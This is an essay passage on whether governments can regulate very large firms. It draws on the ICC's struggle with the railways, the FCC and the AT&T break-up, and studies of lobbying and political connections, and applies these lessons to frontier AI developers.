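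Three years after the order, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company* that the ICC had no power to issue it. The Court reasoned that deciding whether a past rate was reasonable was a judicial act, while setting a future rate was a legislative one. It said Congress would have to grant such a large power expressly, and quoted the laws of Georgia, Illinois and other states that had done so. The ICC could still condemn a rate of, say, a dollar, but the railway could then charge 99 cents and the customer would have to bring a new complaint.

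The second case concerned Troy, Alabama, which paid more for freight from the east than Montgomery did, although the trains reached Troy first. In *ICC v. Alabama Midland Railway Co*, the U.S. Supreme Court majority accepted that competition for Montgomery's traffic could make the circumstances dissimilar, in which case section 4 did not apply. Railways charged less for long journeys mainly where they had competitors, so the exception covered most of the cases the section was meant to address. The Court also approved the practice of hearing new evidence. Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, thought the decision went far to make the ICC "a useless body for all practical purposes".

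The ICC won only one appeal in the Supreme Court between 1897 and 1906, according to an encyclopedia entry on the Maximum Rate case, *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*. Historians often repeat another count, in which the railways won 15 of 16 cases between 1887 and 1905.

This dismal record only partly supports the idea that capital defeats regulation. Money paid for the railways' lawyers and allowed the railways to wait, but the legal openings they used came from how Congress had written the Act and from the habits of judges. Merrill shows that nineteenth-century federal courts reheard from the beginning almost every kind of official decision they reviewed, including those on patents and customs duties. The subversion cost was low because the procedure made delay cheap, and a much smaller railway than the Pennsylvania could have used the same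 defences.

### How the state caught up

After the Maximum Rate decision, Congress could simply have granted the ICC the missing power in plain words, but it took nine years to do so. Politicians from the South and West wanted a strong ICC subject to little judicial review. The railways and their Republican allies wanted a specialised court to review the ICC, and permission to form "pools", in which competing lines shared traffic or revenue.

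The railways supported the first new law, the Elkins Act of 1903, because rebates cost them money. A large customer, such as an oil refiner, could play one line off against another to get a discount. The act made it an offence to depart from a published rate, both for the railway that gave the discount and for the customer who took it. But it gave the ICC no power to limit published rates. Gordon notes in *Hepburn Act* that abuses remained widespread despite the law.

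Theodore Roosevelt campaigned on regulatory reform in 1904 and then asked Congress to let revised rates take effect at once. Stephen Elkins, the senator behind the 1903 Act and an investor in railways and coal, quoted that request in the Senate in April 1906 (*Speech of Hon. Stephen B. Elkins*). The Hepburn Act became law that June.

The Hepburn Act allowed the ICC to set a maximum rate after holding a hearing and condemning the existing one. The ICC's orders also took effect automatically, after at least thirty days, unless a court suspended them. A railway that disobeyed an order in force faced a penalty of $5,000 for each offence. Merrill thinks historians have paid too little attention to the automatic orders. Previously, a railway could ignore an order and wait for the ICC to sue, but now it had to quickly persuade a court to suspend the order.

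How much this would help depended on what the judge could reconsider. The Senate argued about that for nearly four months, failed to agree, and passed an Act that did not mention it. The Supreme Court then chose to narrow its own review. In 1907 it refused to reweigh the evidence in a rate case. In 1910 it said it could not set aside a lawful order merely because it thought the order unwise, and in 1912 it accepted findings supported by "substantial evidence".

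Merrill argues that the justices saw the public's anger and backed off before Congress did something more drastic. This is hard to prove, since judges rarely put such motives in their opinions. But the 1907 case is good evidence for it because it arose under the original 1887 Act, so the Court had changed its approach without any change in the law's wording.

The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 went further by letting the ICC suspend a proposed rate increase while it investigated, and by requiring the railway to prove that the higher rate was reasonable. In 1918 the U.S. Supreme Court limited this burden of proof to disputes about whether the new rate was reasonable in itself, but those were the disputes that mattered most to the public. The Act also removed the words about similar circumstances that had led to the ICC's defeat in the Troy case, and gave the ICC authority over telegraph and telephone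 companies. The railways got their specialised court, but it reviewed the ICC so aggressively that it made enemies in Congress, which abolished it in 1913.

Also in 1913, Congress passed the Valuation Act, which required the ICC to list and value the property of every railway in the country, down to the bridges and locomotives. Under a Supreme Court rule from 1898, a railway could challenge rates that denied it a fair return on the fair value of its property. The railways had their own estimates of that value, and the ICC had none to counter them. The valuation took nearly twenty years, so it was of little use to the commissioners who first needed the figures.

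In December 1917, with the country at war and freight trains stuck outside the eastern ports, President Woodrow Wilson took over the railways. The government ran them until March 1920. No company was large enough to refuse, but the government needed the railways badly and promised their owners a payment equal to their average operating income over three fairly prosperous years. The arrangement cost the Treasury more than a billion dollars.

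The Transportation Act of 1920 gave the railways back to their owners and left the ICC with more power than ever. The commission could now set minimum as well as maximum rates, and railways needed its approval to issue securities, merge, build a line or abandon one.

| Measure | What it changed | Years after the 1887 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Elkins Act, 1903 | Fines for customers as well as railways over secret discounts | 16 |
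| Hepburn Act, 1906 | Maximum rates; orders bind unless the railway gets a court to stop them; seven commissioners instead of five | 19 |
| Mann-Elkins Act, 1910 | ICC can suspend increases; railway must justify them | 23 |
| Valuation Act, 1913 | ICC makes its own estimate of what railways are worth; needs engineers and accountants | 26 |
| Federal operation, 1917–1920 | Government runs the railways and sets their rates | 30 |
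| Transportation Act, 1920 | Minimum rates; control of securities, mergers and new lines; more staff | 33 |

Effective control probably dates from 1910, 23 years after the first law, when the ICC could stop a rate increase before it took effect. The date would be 1906 if the power to cap rates was enough, or 1912 if control also required the Court's last concession on evidence.

Stone and Landry report that the ICC's staff also grew, more than quintupling between 1890 and 1909 and reaching 2,000 by the end of the 1920s. In fiscal year 1928, one ICC division decided 1,017 cases.

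Commissioners were seldom specialists. Glock (2022), in *The Novice Administrative State*, examined every appointment to five federal commissions between 1887 and 1935 and found that political and regional balance counted for more than knowledge of the industry, at least until the late 1920s. Many appointees were former politicians. Their supporters expected them to learn on the job by hearing cases, and to be more consistent than the juries that would otherwise decide them. The ICC caught up mainly through legal powers and experience rather than expert leadership.

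### Did the railways want to be regulated?

Gabriel Kolko, a historian of the American left, rejected this story's assumption that the ICC and the railways were opponents. In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) he argued that railway leaders were among the strongest supporters of federal regulation, because rate wars were ruining them and their private agreements to stop the wars kept collapsing. He relied largely on their own statements in letters, trade journals and testimony to Congress. Stone and Landry mention a claim that the railways wrote the 1887 Act.

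The Elkins Act fits Kolko's account well, but the 1887 Act fits it less well because its fifth section banned pools, which the railways wanted most, and made each day of a pool a separate offence. Congress did not allow pools again until 1920, and then only with the ICC's consent. The executives' words can also be read another way, since a railway that expected some regulation might well prefer one federal law to dozens of state laws without wanting either. Merrill adds that Kolko dismissed the Senate debate of 1906 as a sideshow because he had missed the importance of automatic orders.

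Albro Martin came close to the opposite conclusion in *Enterprise Denied* (1971). He argued that after 1906 the ICC held rates down while wages and prices rose, so the railways could not raise the capital they needed. He relied on figures for costs, rates and investment, and on the railways' repeated requests for rate increases. In 1911, for instance, the ICC rejected large increases that the eastern and western lines had requested. On this account, the ICC was partly to blame for the wartime breakdown.

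The effect of regulation is hard to separate from other causes, such as the completion of the main network and reckless finance at some companies. Merrill also mentions signs of underinvestment around the turn of the century, before the ICC could set any rates. Martin's critics can dispute how much damage the ICC's refusals did, but the railways still had to accept them.

A third group, mostly economists, saw the ICC as the manager of a cartel. Paul MacAvoy studied rates for grain travelling from Chicago to the east coast. In 1965 he reported that rates became steadier after 1887, when the ICC was in effect policing the prices the railways had agreed on, and that the agreements broke down again once the Supreme Court had weakened the ICC. This is better evidence than speeches because it shows what customers paid, but it covers only one kind of traffic on one set of routes. The cartel view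 fits later decades more easily. From 1920 the ICC could forbid a railway to charge too little, and in 1935, after lorries had begun to undercut the railways, Congress put lorries under the ICC as well.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because each best fits a different period. The railways helped shape the early laws and benefited from some of them, then lost control of rates between about 1906 and 1917, and afterwards got a regulator that protected them from competition. The middle period matters most here. If Martin is even partly right, a regulator that was nearly powerless in 1897 could deny the country's largest firms the prices they wanted within fifteen years.

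### Britain's option to buy

Britain tried to prepare for the problem much earlier. William Gladstone's Railway Regulation Act of 1844 let the state buy any line authorised from that year on, once 21 years had passed. The price was 25 times the line's average annual profit over the previous three years. A line earning £100,000 a year would cost £2.5 million, and the price would double if its profit did. The state could also revise the charges of a new line that earned 10% or more on its capital.

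Gladstone had wanted a stronger law but made concessions when the companies protested. The Act left out the main lines that Parliament had already authorised. The industry also had many supporters in Parliament. In 1845, 157 members of the House of Commons appeared on the lists of subscribers to new railway companies. No government ever used the Act's option to buy the railways. A royal commission advised against purchase in 1867, and Britain nationalised its railways in 1948 under a new law.

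In 1894 Parliament passed an Act that made railways justify any recent increase in their rates, 16 years before the American Congress did something similar. Many members of Parliament were railway investors, but that was apparently not enough to stop a law that traders and farmers badly wanted.

### What closed the gap

The ICC never came close to matching the railways in money or staff. At the end of the 1920s it had 2,000 employees, and the railways had about 1.7 million. The important changes were in who had to go to court, who had to prove the case, and what happened to the rate in the meantime. None of these changes required the ICC to be nearly as large as the railways.

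Strengthening the ICC required a legislature willing to act, and the railways' opponents had some advantages in securing one. Merchants and farmers saw the rates on their bills, lived in nearly every congressional district, and often had enough money to organise. The railways also could not move their tracks to another country. Without those conditions, the ICC might have remained as weak as it was in 1897.

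The railways' slow growth also helped the ICC. Their combined revenue rose from about $1.05 billion in 1890 to $2.4 billion in 1909, taking most of two decades to double, while the ICC's staff more than quintupled. Congress was 19 years late in granting the power to cap rates, but by then the industry was only two or three times its original size. The cap applied only to future rates, so customers who had paid the disputed rates in the meantime did not get their money back through it.

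## The Bell telephone system and the Federal Communications Commission

The ICC faced hundreds of railways, many of them close to bankruptcy. American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) is a harder test because it was a single, steadily profitable company that ran most of the American telephone industry for some seventy years. In its group of companies, the Bell System, Western Electric made the equipment, Bell Laboratories did the research, the Long Lines department carried long-distance calls, and 22 local companies owned the wires into people's homes.

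By 1913 AT&T was buying independent telephone companies and refusing to connect many of the others to its long-distance lines, and the Justice Department was threatening to use the antitrust laws. That December Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice-president, promised the Attorney General in a letter that AT&T would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, let independents use its long-distance lines, and stop buying competitors without the approval of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). These promises, known as the Kingsbury Commitment, ended the antitrust threat and left AT&T's core business intact. In 1921 Congress allowed telephone mergers again if the ICC approved them, and AT&T resumed buying competitors.

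The ICC had held authority over telephones since 1910 but focused on railways. In 1934 Congress transferred that authority to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also licensed broadcasters. The FCC oversaw interstate calls and left local rates to the states.

For three decades the FCC relied on what it called "continuous surveillance". Long-distance calls were getting cheaper to carry, and the FCC took credit for rate cuts that AT&T volunteered, as Robinson, Verveer and colleagues explain in a review of telephone regulation after the break-up. Glen Robinson, an FCC commissioner in the mid-1970s, recalls that even minor disputes about broadcasting usually took priority over telephones. Some states did less. In the late 1960s Minnesota had three people to regulate its local Bell company: a secretary, an accountant and someone with no particular profession who read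 the company's annual reports.

### The decree of 1956

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, but seven years later it settled without a separation. Judge Greene, who eventually approved the break-up, recounted this history in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (Greene, 1982), drawing on a congressional investigation.

During the Korean War the president of Bell Laboratories asked the Secretary of Defense to have the case suspended. The Defense Department made the request, and the Attorney General refused. The next administration was friendlier to AT&T. According to a memorandum by AT&T's general counsel, Attorney General Herbert Brownell said in June 1953 that AT&T could easily find some practices to give up "with no real injury" to its business. A few weeks later the new Secretary of Defense wrote to Brownell, in a letter AT&T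 had drafted, that splitting off Western Electric would damage vital defence projects. When the Justice Department asked the FCC for its opinion, AT&T contacted every commissioner, and the FCC replied that it did not consider a separation essential.

The 1956 decree limited AT&T to regulated communications and Western Electric to making the kind of equipment the Bell System used, and it required both to license their patents. A court approved the decree at a hearing whose transcript is six pages long.

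AT&T probably spent very little on influencing the government's lawsuit against it compared with what it stood to lose. The Defense Department relied on Western Electric and did much of the persuading, so AT&T did not have to threaten anyone. Its defence work mattered more here than its size, because that work gave it an ally inside the government.

### What the FCC could not see

By the end of the 1970s, AT&T was the largest company in the world. Greene put its 1980 revenue at more than $50 billion, almost 2% of American gross national product. AT&T employed over a million people, more than any other employer in the country except the federal government. The FCC's Common Carrier Bureau, which regulated telephone companies, had a few hundred staff. The Bureau's figures below come from Robinson and colleagues and cover its Washington office.

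| Period | AT&T | Common Carrier Bureau |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Revenue of $17 billion | 131 staff; budget of $2.6 million |
| Late 1970s | Revenue of $45 billion and net telephone assets of $99 billion in 1979 | 244 staff; budget of $7.7 million in 1977 |
| 1989 | Broken up five years earlier | 297 staff; budget of $21.3 million |

In 1970, AT&T's revenue was about 6,500 times the Bureau's budget. The budget nearly tripled over the decade, but AT&T's revenue grew almost as fast and was still about 5,800 times as large at the end.

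More staff would have helped, but the FCC also had a knowledge gap that came from AT&T buying equipment from itself. Regulators normally let a telephone company collect enough revenue, $R$, to cover its costs and earn a fair return on its investment:

$$R = E + rB$$

$E$ is the company's expenses, including depreciation. $B$ is the value of its lines, exchanges and other plant, known as the rate base, and $r$ is the permitted rate of return. Suppose Western Electric sells a local Bell company a switchboard for $1 million when a competitive supplier would charge $800,000. AT&T keeps the extra $200,000 as Western Electric's profit. The full price enters $B$, so at a return of 8% customers pay an extra $16,000 in the first year. They also repay the $200,000 through depreciation over the life of the switchboard. An auditor who examines the local company's books will find nothing wrong, because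 the company did pay $1 million.

Regulators could not easily compare Western Electric's prices to the Bell System with what other customers paid, because Western Electric had few other customers and the 1956 decree kept it that way. An investigation in the 1930s had concluded that the Bell System paid Western Electric "unnecessarily large prices", according to Time's *Faults Found*. In 1965 the FCC promised to examine the prices again.

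The FCC finally set out to do so in January 1971, in two stages. The first would settle $r$, and the second would examine $E$ and $B$, including Western Electric's prices. In December, with the first stage well advanced, the FCC dropped the second. The majority explained in the FCC's *In the Matter of American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1971) that they had too few people to staff the hearings or even prepare for them. Robert Bartley, who voted with the majority, called this a frank admission that the FCC lacked "the minimum capabilities to carry out our most fundamental statutory responsibilities".

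Another commissioner, Nicholas Johnson, dissented and gave an example of why the abandoned stage mattered more than the rate of return, which the FCC was working on instead. If the rate base is $50 billion, cutting the return from 10% to 8% saves customers $1 billion a year. If the rate base should be $20 billion, correcting it saves them $3 billion a year with the return still at 10%.

The Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* also mentions the FCC's statement in the early 1970s that it could not effectively regulate Western Electric's prices, but attributes the problem to the FCC's limited legal power over equipment prices. Both explanations may be right. The FCC could not tell Western Electric what to charge, and it had too few people to work out how much of the price to disallow when it set telephone rates.

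The commissioners disagreed about who was to blame for the shortage. Bartley blamed years of stingy budgets. H. Rex Lee, who also dissented, pointed out that Congress had just granted all the money the White House budget office had approved for the FCC. Johnson thought the FCC had never properly asked for what the job required. Whoever was right, the federal government could easily have afforded a bigger Bureau. Its small budget was a political choice, so it is weak evidence about whether AT&T had outgrown the state.

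The FCC tried again with a task force that studied AT&T from January 1974 to February 1976 and left 259 cubic feet of records, according to the FCC's own list. But *Legislative and Regulatory Actions Needed* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the FCC still concentrated on the rate of return and paid little attention to the carriers' investments and expenses. Since 1978 the FCC had been trying, without success, to modernise the accounts that telephone companies had to keep. It had also struggled for 20 years to divide costs sensibly among different services. Dividing them had become urgent because AT&T now had competitors in some markets and could undercut them there while overcharging customers who had no choice.

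Two former heads of the Bureau testified at AT&T's antitrust trial in 1981, one during the government's case and the other during AT&T's. Both told Greene that the FCC had never been able to enforce the law effectively against the company. They blamed the FCC's structure and budget, and the difficulty of getting information out of AT&T. Greene thought a "poorly-staffed government agency" was no more likely to succeed in future against a corporation "with almost unlimited resources". He was reviewing a settlement and never ruled on whether AT&T had broken the law, but he had already heard over 90% of the evidence.

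### Why AT&T lost anyway

The challenge began with small companies that wanted to connect equipment or lines to AT&T's network. In 1968 the FCC struck down AT&T's ban on attaching other firms' equipment. AT&T then required customers to use a protective device, which it supplied slowly and charged for. In 1969 the FCC let a start-up called MCI offer private lines between St. Louis and Chicago. In 1974 MCI applied to offer an ordinary long-distance service. The FCC refused, and in 1977 a federal appeals court overruled it. The following year the same court held that AT&T had to connect MCI's calls.

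MCI also sued AT&T for damages in 1974 and won $1.8 billion, though the courts later cut the award substantially. In Glaeser and Shleifer's theory, a firm loses its advantage in court when its opponent can also afford to fight. MCI was far smaller than AT&T, but its survival was at stake. It also knew from its own dealings how AT&T treated competitors, which the FCC had to learn second-hand.

The Justice Department filed its own suit against AT&T in November 1974. The 1956 settlement had embarrassed the department, and after Watergate the new Attorney General wanted to restore its reputation. Disputes over jurisdiction and documents stopped the exchange of evidence for more than thirty months. At the trial, which began in 1981, the government called close to a hundred witnesses and AT&T called about 250.

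The Defense Department again claimed that breaking up AT&T would endanger national security, the Commerce Department worried about Japanese competition, and a task force drawn from several departments formally recommended dropping the case. President Reagan left the decision to William Baxter, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, who wanted to continue. The Attorney General backed Baxter, mainly because he resented other departments interfering in his own. The same kind of pressure had worked in the 1950s, so the outcome may have depended on who was Attorney General and who headed the Antitrust Division in 1981.

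In September 1981 Greene refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the government's evidence showed violations over a long period, and that AT&T now had to rebut it. AT&T's executives feared he would take away Western Electric. They had lobbied Congress for years for a gentler solution, but a House subcommittee chairman was blocking the bill they wanted. They also wanted to sell computers, which the 1956 decree did not allow. On 8 January 1982 they agreed to give up the local companies if the old restrictions were removed. The local companies separated from AT&T on 1 January 1984.

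The government chose to separate the local companies from AT&T because AT&T's power over its competitors came from owning the local wires, which MCI needed to complete its calls. A court could have ordered AT&T to treat MCI fairly, but someone would have had to check every price, delay and bad connection. Judge Greene saw evidence that AT&T had moved from one tactic to another for thirty years as regulators and courts closed each one off. He thought that supervising such an order would mean building a second version of the FCC's Common Carrier Bureau inside the courts. Once separated, the local companies would have no long-distance business of their own to favour.

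The same change dealt with Western Electric's prices, which the FCC had stopped trying to control in 1971, by giving the local companies' purchasing managers a choice of supplier. The local companies bought 92% of their telecommunications equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58% four years later, according to Lawrence's *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*.

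The break-up made one impossible task mostly unnecessary but created a good deal of ordinary work, so total supervision did not shrink. The Bureau kept growing because the FCC now had to referee among competitors. Between July 1983 and June 1990, Greene issued more than forty opinions interpreting, enforcing or changing the decree, so the industry in effect had an additional regulator.

The FCC was more useful than the trial testimony suggests, because it could allow other firms to compete even though it could not control AT&T's costs. Kramer (2022), in *A Lesson from the Landmark AT&T Breakup*, argues that FCC rulings from around 1960 created the competitors that the break-up was meant to protect, and that the decree borrowed the FCC's definitions and much of its scheme for equal access. This argument is mostly persuasive, although the appeals court had to push the FCC into the most important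 step.

### Was the break-up worth it?

Charles Brown, AT&T's chairman at the time of the break-up, thought most households and small businesses had gained nothing from it except expense, confusion and trouble getting repairs. In *Questions and Answers with the Three Major Figures of Divestiture* (Baxter, Brown and colleagues, recorded in 1989), he recalls predicting that local rates would rise by 8 to 10% a year for four or five years, which is about what happened. AT&T had always said that its long-distance profits kept local calls cheap. Surveys after the break-up also found customers less satisfied with their service.

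Robinson objects that the break-up may have been unnecessary, because he thinks the FCC and the courts had already made full competition unstoppable by 1980. He calls the antitrust case "almost anticlimactic". Many of the separated companies later merged again, and in 2005 one of the former local companies bought AT&T and took its name.

Baxter admitted that the decree was "a wager", made without good data on how much efficiency the split would sacrifice. Brown called it "a hell of a bet." Baxter thought it had paid off, but Greene denied that it had been a gamble. Greene said the FCC's ineffectiveness had led to the lawsuit.

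The evidence on innovation favours Baxter and Greene. Lawrence cites research showing that Bell Laboratories, contrary to many people's fears, produced no fewer high-quality patents, and that the industry as a whole produced more patents of more kinds. Lawrence was a policy director in the division that had brought the case, so he is not neutral. Long-distance prices also fell sharply, as Brown acknowledged. Who gained overall is less clear, because economists at the trial disagreed about whether long-distance calls had subsidised local ones or the other way round.

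Robinson's objection is weaker on control. Without the break-up, AT&T would still have owned the wires its competitors needed, and the FCC would still have had to catch it cheating.

### Two lessons drawn for AI

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the remaining monopolies to competition by letting local, long-distance and cable companies enter one another's markets. It also required the FCC to deal with chokepoints, the facilities that competitors could not do without. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, uses the act as a model for regulating AI in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026). He sees similar chokepoints in chips, cloud computing and AI models, and expects their owners to use them to capture the market for applications. He argues that technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define, so they should regulate how the owners behave. Under his proposal, an independent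 expert agency would first guarantee fair access to compute and models, then oversee safety, civil rights and consumer protection.

Wheeler concedes that after the Telecommunications Act of 1996 "scale won". Telephone, cable and broadcasting companies merged despite the Act and more than 100 FCC rulemakings and other actions under it. The Act is therefore a poor example of a law that stopped firms from growing, though it may have limited how they used their size. Wheeler also claims that nobody can audit AI systems until there is open access to them, but a legislature can give inspectors a right of access without giving one to competitors, as the EU has done.

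Mark Jamison (2026), in *On AI's 70th Birthday, A Warning About Excessive Regulation*, draws the opposite lesson from the Justice Department's 1956 antitrust settlements with AT&T and IBM. He argues that officials were thinking about telephones and punch-card machines and missed the coming merger of computing and communications. A workshop at Dartmouth College gave artificial intelligence its name that summer, and one of its organisers worked at Bell Laboratories. Jamison accepts that nobody can know whether the settlements slowed AI down.

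The criticism is fair when applied to the ban that kept AT&T out of computing. Baxter himself called the 1956 restrictions "an abomination". But the government had wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric and settled for the ban instead. AT&T accepted it to keep Western Electric, and its managers did not think they were losing much. The ban is at least as good an example of weak enforcement as of excessive enforcement. It also had an unplanned benefit, because by 1982 AT&T was willing to give up its local companies to escape it.

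### How well the comparison with AI holds

| | Railways | Bell System | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of growth | Revenue took most of two decades to double | The country's telephone plant more than doubled in ten years | Much faster; OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years |
| Physical network | Fixed track | Fixed wires | Fixed data centres, but anyone can copy a model's files |
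| Reach | National | Almost entirely national | Worldwide |
| Ease of inspection | Published rates, which customers could check | Internal prices that outsiders could not check | Outsiders can test released models, but not see how firms train or use them internally |
| Military importance | Moved troops and supplies | Ran defence communications and weapons research | Intelligence, cyber operations and planning |
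| Number of firms | About 500 | One dominant firm | A handful of leaders |

The biggest difference between AT&T and AI firms is how fast they change. The Justice Department took just over nine years to get from filing its suit to separating the companies, and AT&T was still recognisably the same business at the end. A case of that length filed in June 2018, when OpenAI released GPT-1, would finish in the middle of 2027. History therefore gives little support for relying on courts to catch up with AI firms later. It gives more support for powers that work before a case is over, such as the ICC's orders after 1906 or the EU's power to restrict a model.

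Location also mattered, because AT&T, like the railways, could not move its network to another country. An AI developer can serve customers abroad from data centres at home, so a country that hosts neither the developer nor its data centres can do little beyond fining it or shutting it out of the market. The American government is in much the same position with its own AI firms as it was with AT&T, but most other governments are not.

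AI models are easier to inspect than the Bell system in one way, because an evaluator can run thousands of tests on a model without visiting a factory, whereas the FCC could not work out a fair price for a switchboard by testing telephone service. But telephone exchanges changed little from year to year, while a developer may replace a model before an inspector has finished testing it. The developer may also use a more capable model internally that no outsider has tested. Staff shortages would hamper an AI regulator almost as much as they did the FCC, which had a legal right to inspect Bell's books but too few accountants to read them.

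Military importance helped AT&T every time the government considered breaking it up, but did not always prevent a breakup. It also made the government more willing to take control. In both world wars the government ran or directed essential industries, and in 1918 it took over the telephone system for a year. An AI developer whose models matter to the armed forces can expect support from the defence ministry, but the government may also try to take control of the firm.

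The East India Company is the extreme case, because it held powers that normally belong to a state. From 1765 it collected taxes in Bengal, and by the early nineteenth century its army of around 200,000 men was larger than Britain's own. It outgrew several Indian states, defeating their rulers and governing their lands, but it never outgrew the British state. When it ran short of money in the 1770s, it had to ask Parliament for a loan, and in return Parliament imposed its first serious controls on the company. A government board supervised its rule from 1784. After the rebellion of 1857, 85 years after the loan request, the Crown took over its territories and army, though for the people of India the same kind of rule mostly continued.

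The number of firms affects which remedies are available. AT&T was a single company that was easy to divide, since its local companies already had their own names, managers and accounts. The breakup worked because the harm came from AT&T's incentive to favour its own businesses, which the separated companies no longer had. Separating cloud computing from model development could likewise reduce unfair treatment of smaller AI firms, but it would do much less about dangerous models. Splitting a developer in two would create two developers with the same reasons to hurry and to keep quiet about problems, and the regulator would have to inspect both.

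Competitors would not fill that gap either. MCI had a strong reason to expose AT&T's misconduct because it was the victim. An AI developer will complain if a competitor blocks its access to chips, but may say nothing about a risky practice that it also follows.

### The cases that history leaves out

Railways and telephones are famous examples of regulation partly because the state eventually acted. Firms that escaped regulation leave fewer court records, and historians have less reason to write about them. Anyone who picks cases from the standard histories will therefore tend to find that the state prevailed.

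On the day AT&T agreed to its break-up, the Justice Department dropped its thirteen-year-old antitrust case against IBM. Baxter thought the case had no merit, so dropping it doesn't prove that IBM was too strong for the government. But books about how the state tamed big business rarely dwell on the case, and they concentrate on large, rich countries. In 1911 an American banana trader financed a successful coup in Honduras, and foreign fruit companies had great influence over its governments for decades afterwards. Honduras's experience may be a better guide than events in Washington for a small state dealing with a foreign AI firm.

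AT&T's history contains some of the missing failures. The government confronted the company over its monopoly in 1913, 1949 and 1974, and broke it up only the third time. Someone who studied the Bell System in 1972, just after the FCC had given up on Western Electric's prices, could reasonably have concluded that the company had permanently outgrown its regulator. A fairer test would start with a list of firms drawn up before anyone knew what would happen to them, and count how often size got them what they wanted.

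## Statistical studies of firm size, political influence and supervision

Economists have studied related questions using data on thousands of ordinary companies. They did not choose the companies by outcome, which avoids the main weakness of the railway and telephone cases. But most of these companies are far smaller than AT&T was, and the studies test single links in the argument, such as whether firms lobby more after a merger, rather than whether a firm ends up beyond its regulator's reach.

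### Mergers and lobbying

Large firms lobby more than small ones, but they also differ in many other ways, so comparing the two is weak evidence that size itself increases lobbying. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) instead tracks the same American companies before and after they merged. Its sample covers about 15,000 firms, mostly publicly listed, from 1999 to 2017.

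The economists treated firms that eventually merged as a single unit from the start, so that combining two lobbying budgets would not count as an increase. For example, if one firm spends $300,000 on lobbying every half-year and another spends $100,000, their combined spending is $400,000. If the merged firm then spends $500,000, the increase is $100,000. They also adjusted for the firms' combined revenue.

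After the average merger, lobbying spending rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or roughly 15 to 35% of what merging firms usually spent. Mergers also raised the chance that a firm would set up its first in-house lobbying team by about 2 percentage points. Such teams tend to last, and firms that set one up lobbied in 87% of the remaining half-years. Campaign donations rose by $4,000 to $10,000, but that result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

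Cowgill and colleagues explain the increase with a model in which firms lobby for a favour of size $R$, such as a barrier that keeps out a competing product. Granting it costs the policymaker $wR^2/2$, where $w$ is the weight the policymaker puts on the public interest, and the firms must make up for that cost. When two firms compete, they give away part of the benefit to customers by undercutting each other. A merged firm keeps more of it, so it will pay for a larger favour. If $A$ measures the size of the market, the favours are

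$$R_{\text{two firms}} = \frac{4(A-1)}{9w-4} \qquad R_{\text{merged}} = \frac{A-1}{2w-1}$$

With $A = 2$ and $w = 1$, the two firms win a favour of 0.8 and spend 0.32 on lobbying between them. The merged firm wins a favour of 1 and spends 0.5. Spending on lobbying rises by more than half, even though the merger adds no factories or workers.

The study is therefore better evidence about the effects of lost competition than about those of size. The increases were larger when the merging firms were big, but frontier developers have grown mainly by raising money and building or renting data centres, rather than by merging. A merger could reduce lobbying in an industry whose firms lobby against each other, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's backers do.

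Firms choose when to merge, so something else could have caused both the merger and the lobbying. The economists got similar results from a second method, based on waves of mergers across the economy. They also found little sign that firms lobbied more before a merger, as they might to get it approved. But they cite a 2023 study by McCarty and Shahshahani that found no strong link between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is. Both results could be right, because industries differ in so many ways that comparing them can easily miss a modest effect within firms.

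The bigger limitation is that lobbying expenses do not show whether the lobbying worked. Cowgill and colleagues cite Correia (2014) and Lambert (2019), who found that well-connected firms were more likely to avoid enforcement. Avoiding enforcement is closer to outgrowing a regulator, although firms with good lawyers and lobbyists may also break fewer rules.

### Politicians on the payroll in Italy

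Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023), in *Connecting to Power*, studied what firms gain from political connections, using records of Italian firms, workers, patents and local elections from 1993 to 2014. Italian local politicians often keep an ordinary job while in office, and local governments issue many of the permits and licences that firms need. The economists counted a firm as connected if it employed at least one local politician. On average, only 4.5% of the firms in an industry were connected, but these firms provided a third of the jobs.

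In their 2020 draft, Akcigit and colleagues describe a "leadership paradox": the largest firm in a market had more politicians per 100 office workers than its closest competitors, but fewer patents. Counting per 100 workers adjusts for firm size, since a firm with 10,000 employees would employ a few councillors by chance.

Employment grew about 3 percentage points faster a year at politically connected firms than at similar unconnected firms, but productivity grew more slowly. Connected firms also survived longer. A firm that employed a high-ranking politician had about a 24% lower risk of closing in any given year than an unconnected firm of the same size.

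Successful firms may simply attract politicians, so the economists also studied elections that one party barely won. When two firms in a town employ politicians from different parties and the vote splits almost evenly, luck largely decides which firm is connected to the party in power. Firms on the winning side then grew much more than those on the losing side, again without a matching gain in productivity.

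This is good evidence that political power helps firms grow. It is weaker evidence about regulation, because the data do not distinguish firms that get pointless paperwork approved faster from firms that escape sensible safety rules. Town councillors also have little in common with a national AI regulator. OpenAI's hiring of Dan Driscoll, a former US Army Secretary, in autumn 2026 is a loose parallel, but Driscoll had already left office and could no longer use it to help the company.

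Markets where more firms had political connections also had fewer new entrants, and the firms that did enter were more likely to have connections themselves. In the published paper, Akcigit and colleagues conclude that the economy as a whole lost more from this than it gained. If the same happened in AI, a government that wanted to punish a leading developer would have fewer alternative suppliers.

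### Does a larger firm need a larger supervisor?

The US Federal Reserve is one of the few regulators that record how much time they spend on each firm. Its supervisors report their hours every week, usually by bank. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) uses these records for about 770 banking groups with assets of at least $1 billion between 1998 and 2014. Supervisors spent about 1,500 hours a year on the average group, which is less than one full-time supervisor works in a year.

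The hours supervisors spent on a bank rose almost in proportion to its assets, with an elasticity close to 1, so a bank with 10% more assets got about 10% more hours. But supervisors chose how to spend those hours, and they worry disproportionately about large banks, whose failure would hurt the whole economy. They may therefore give large banks more attention than it takes to make them as safe as small ones.

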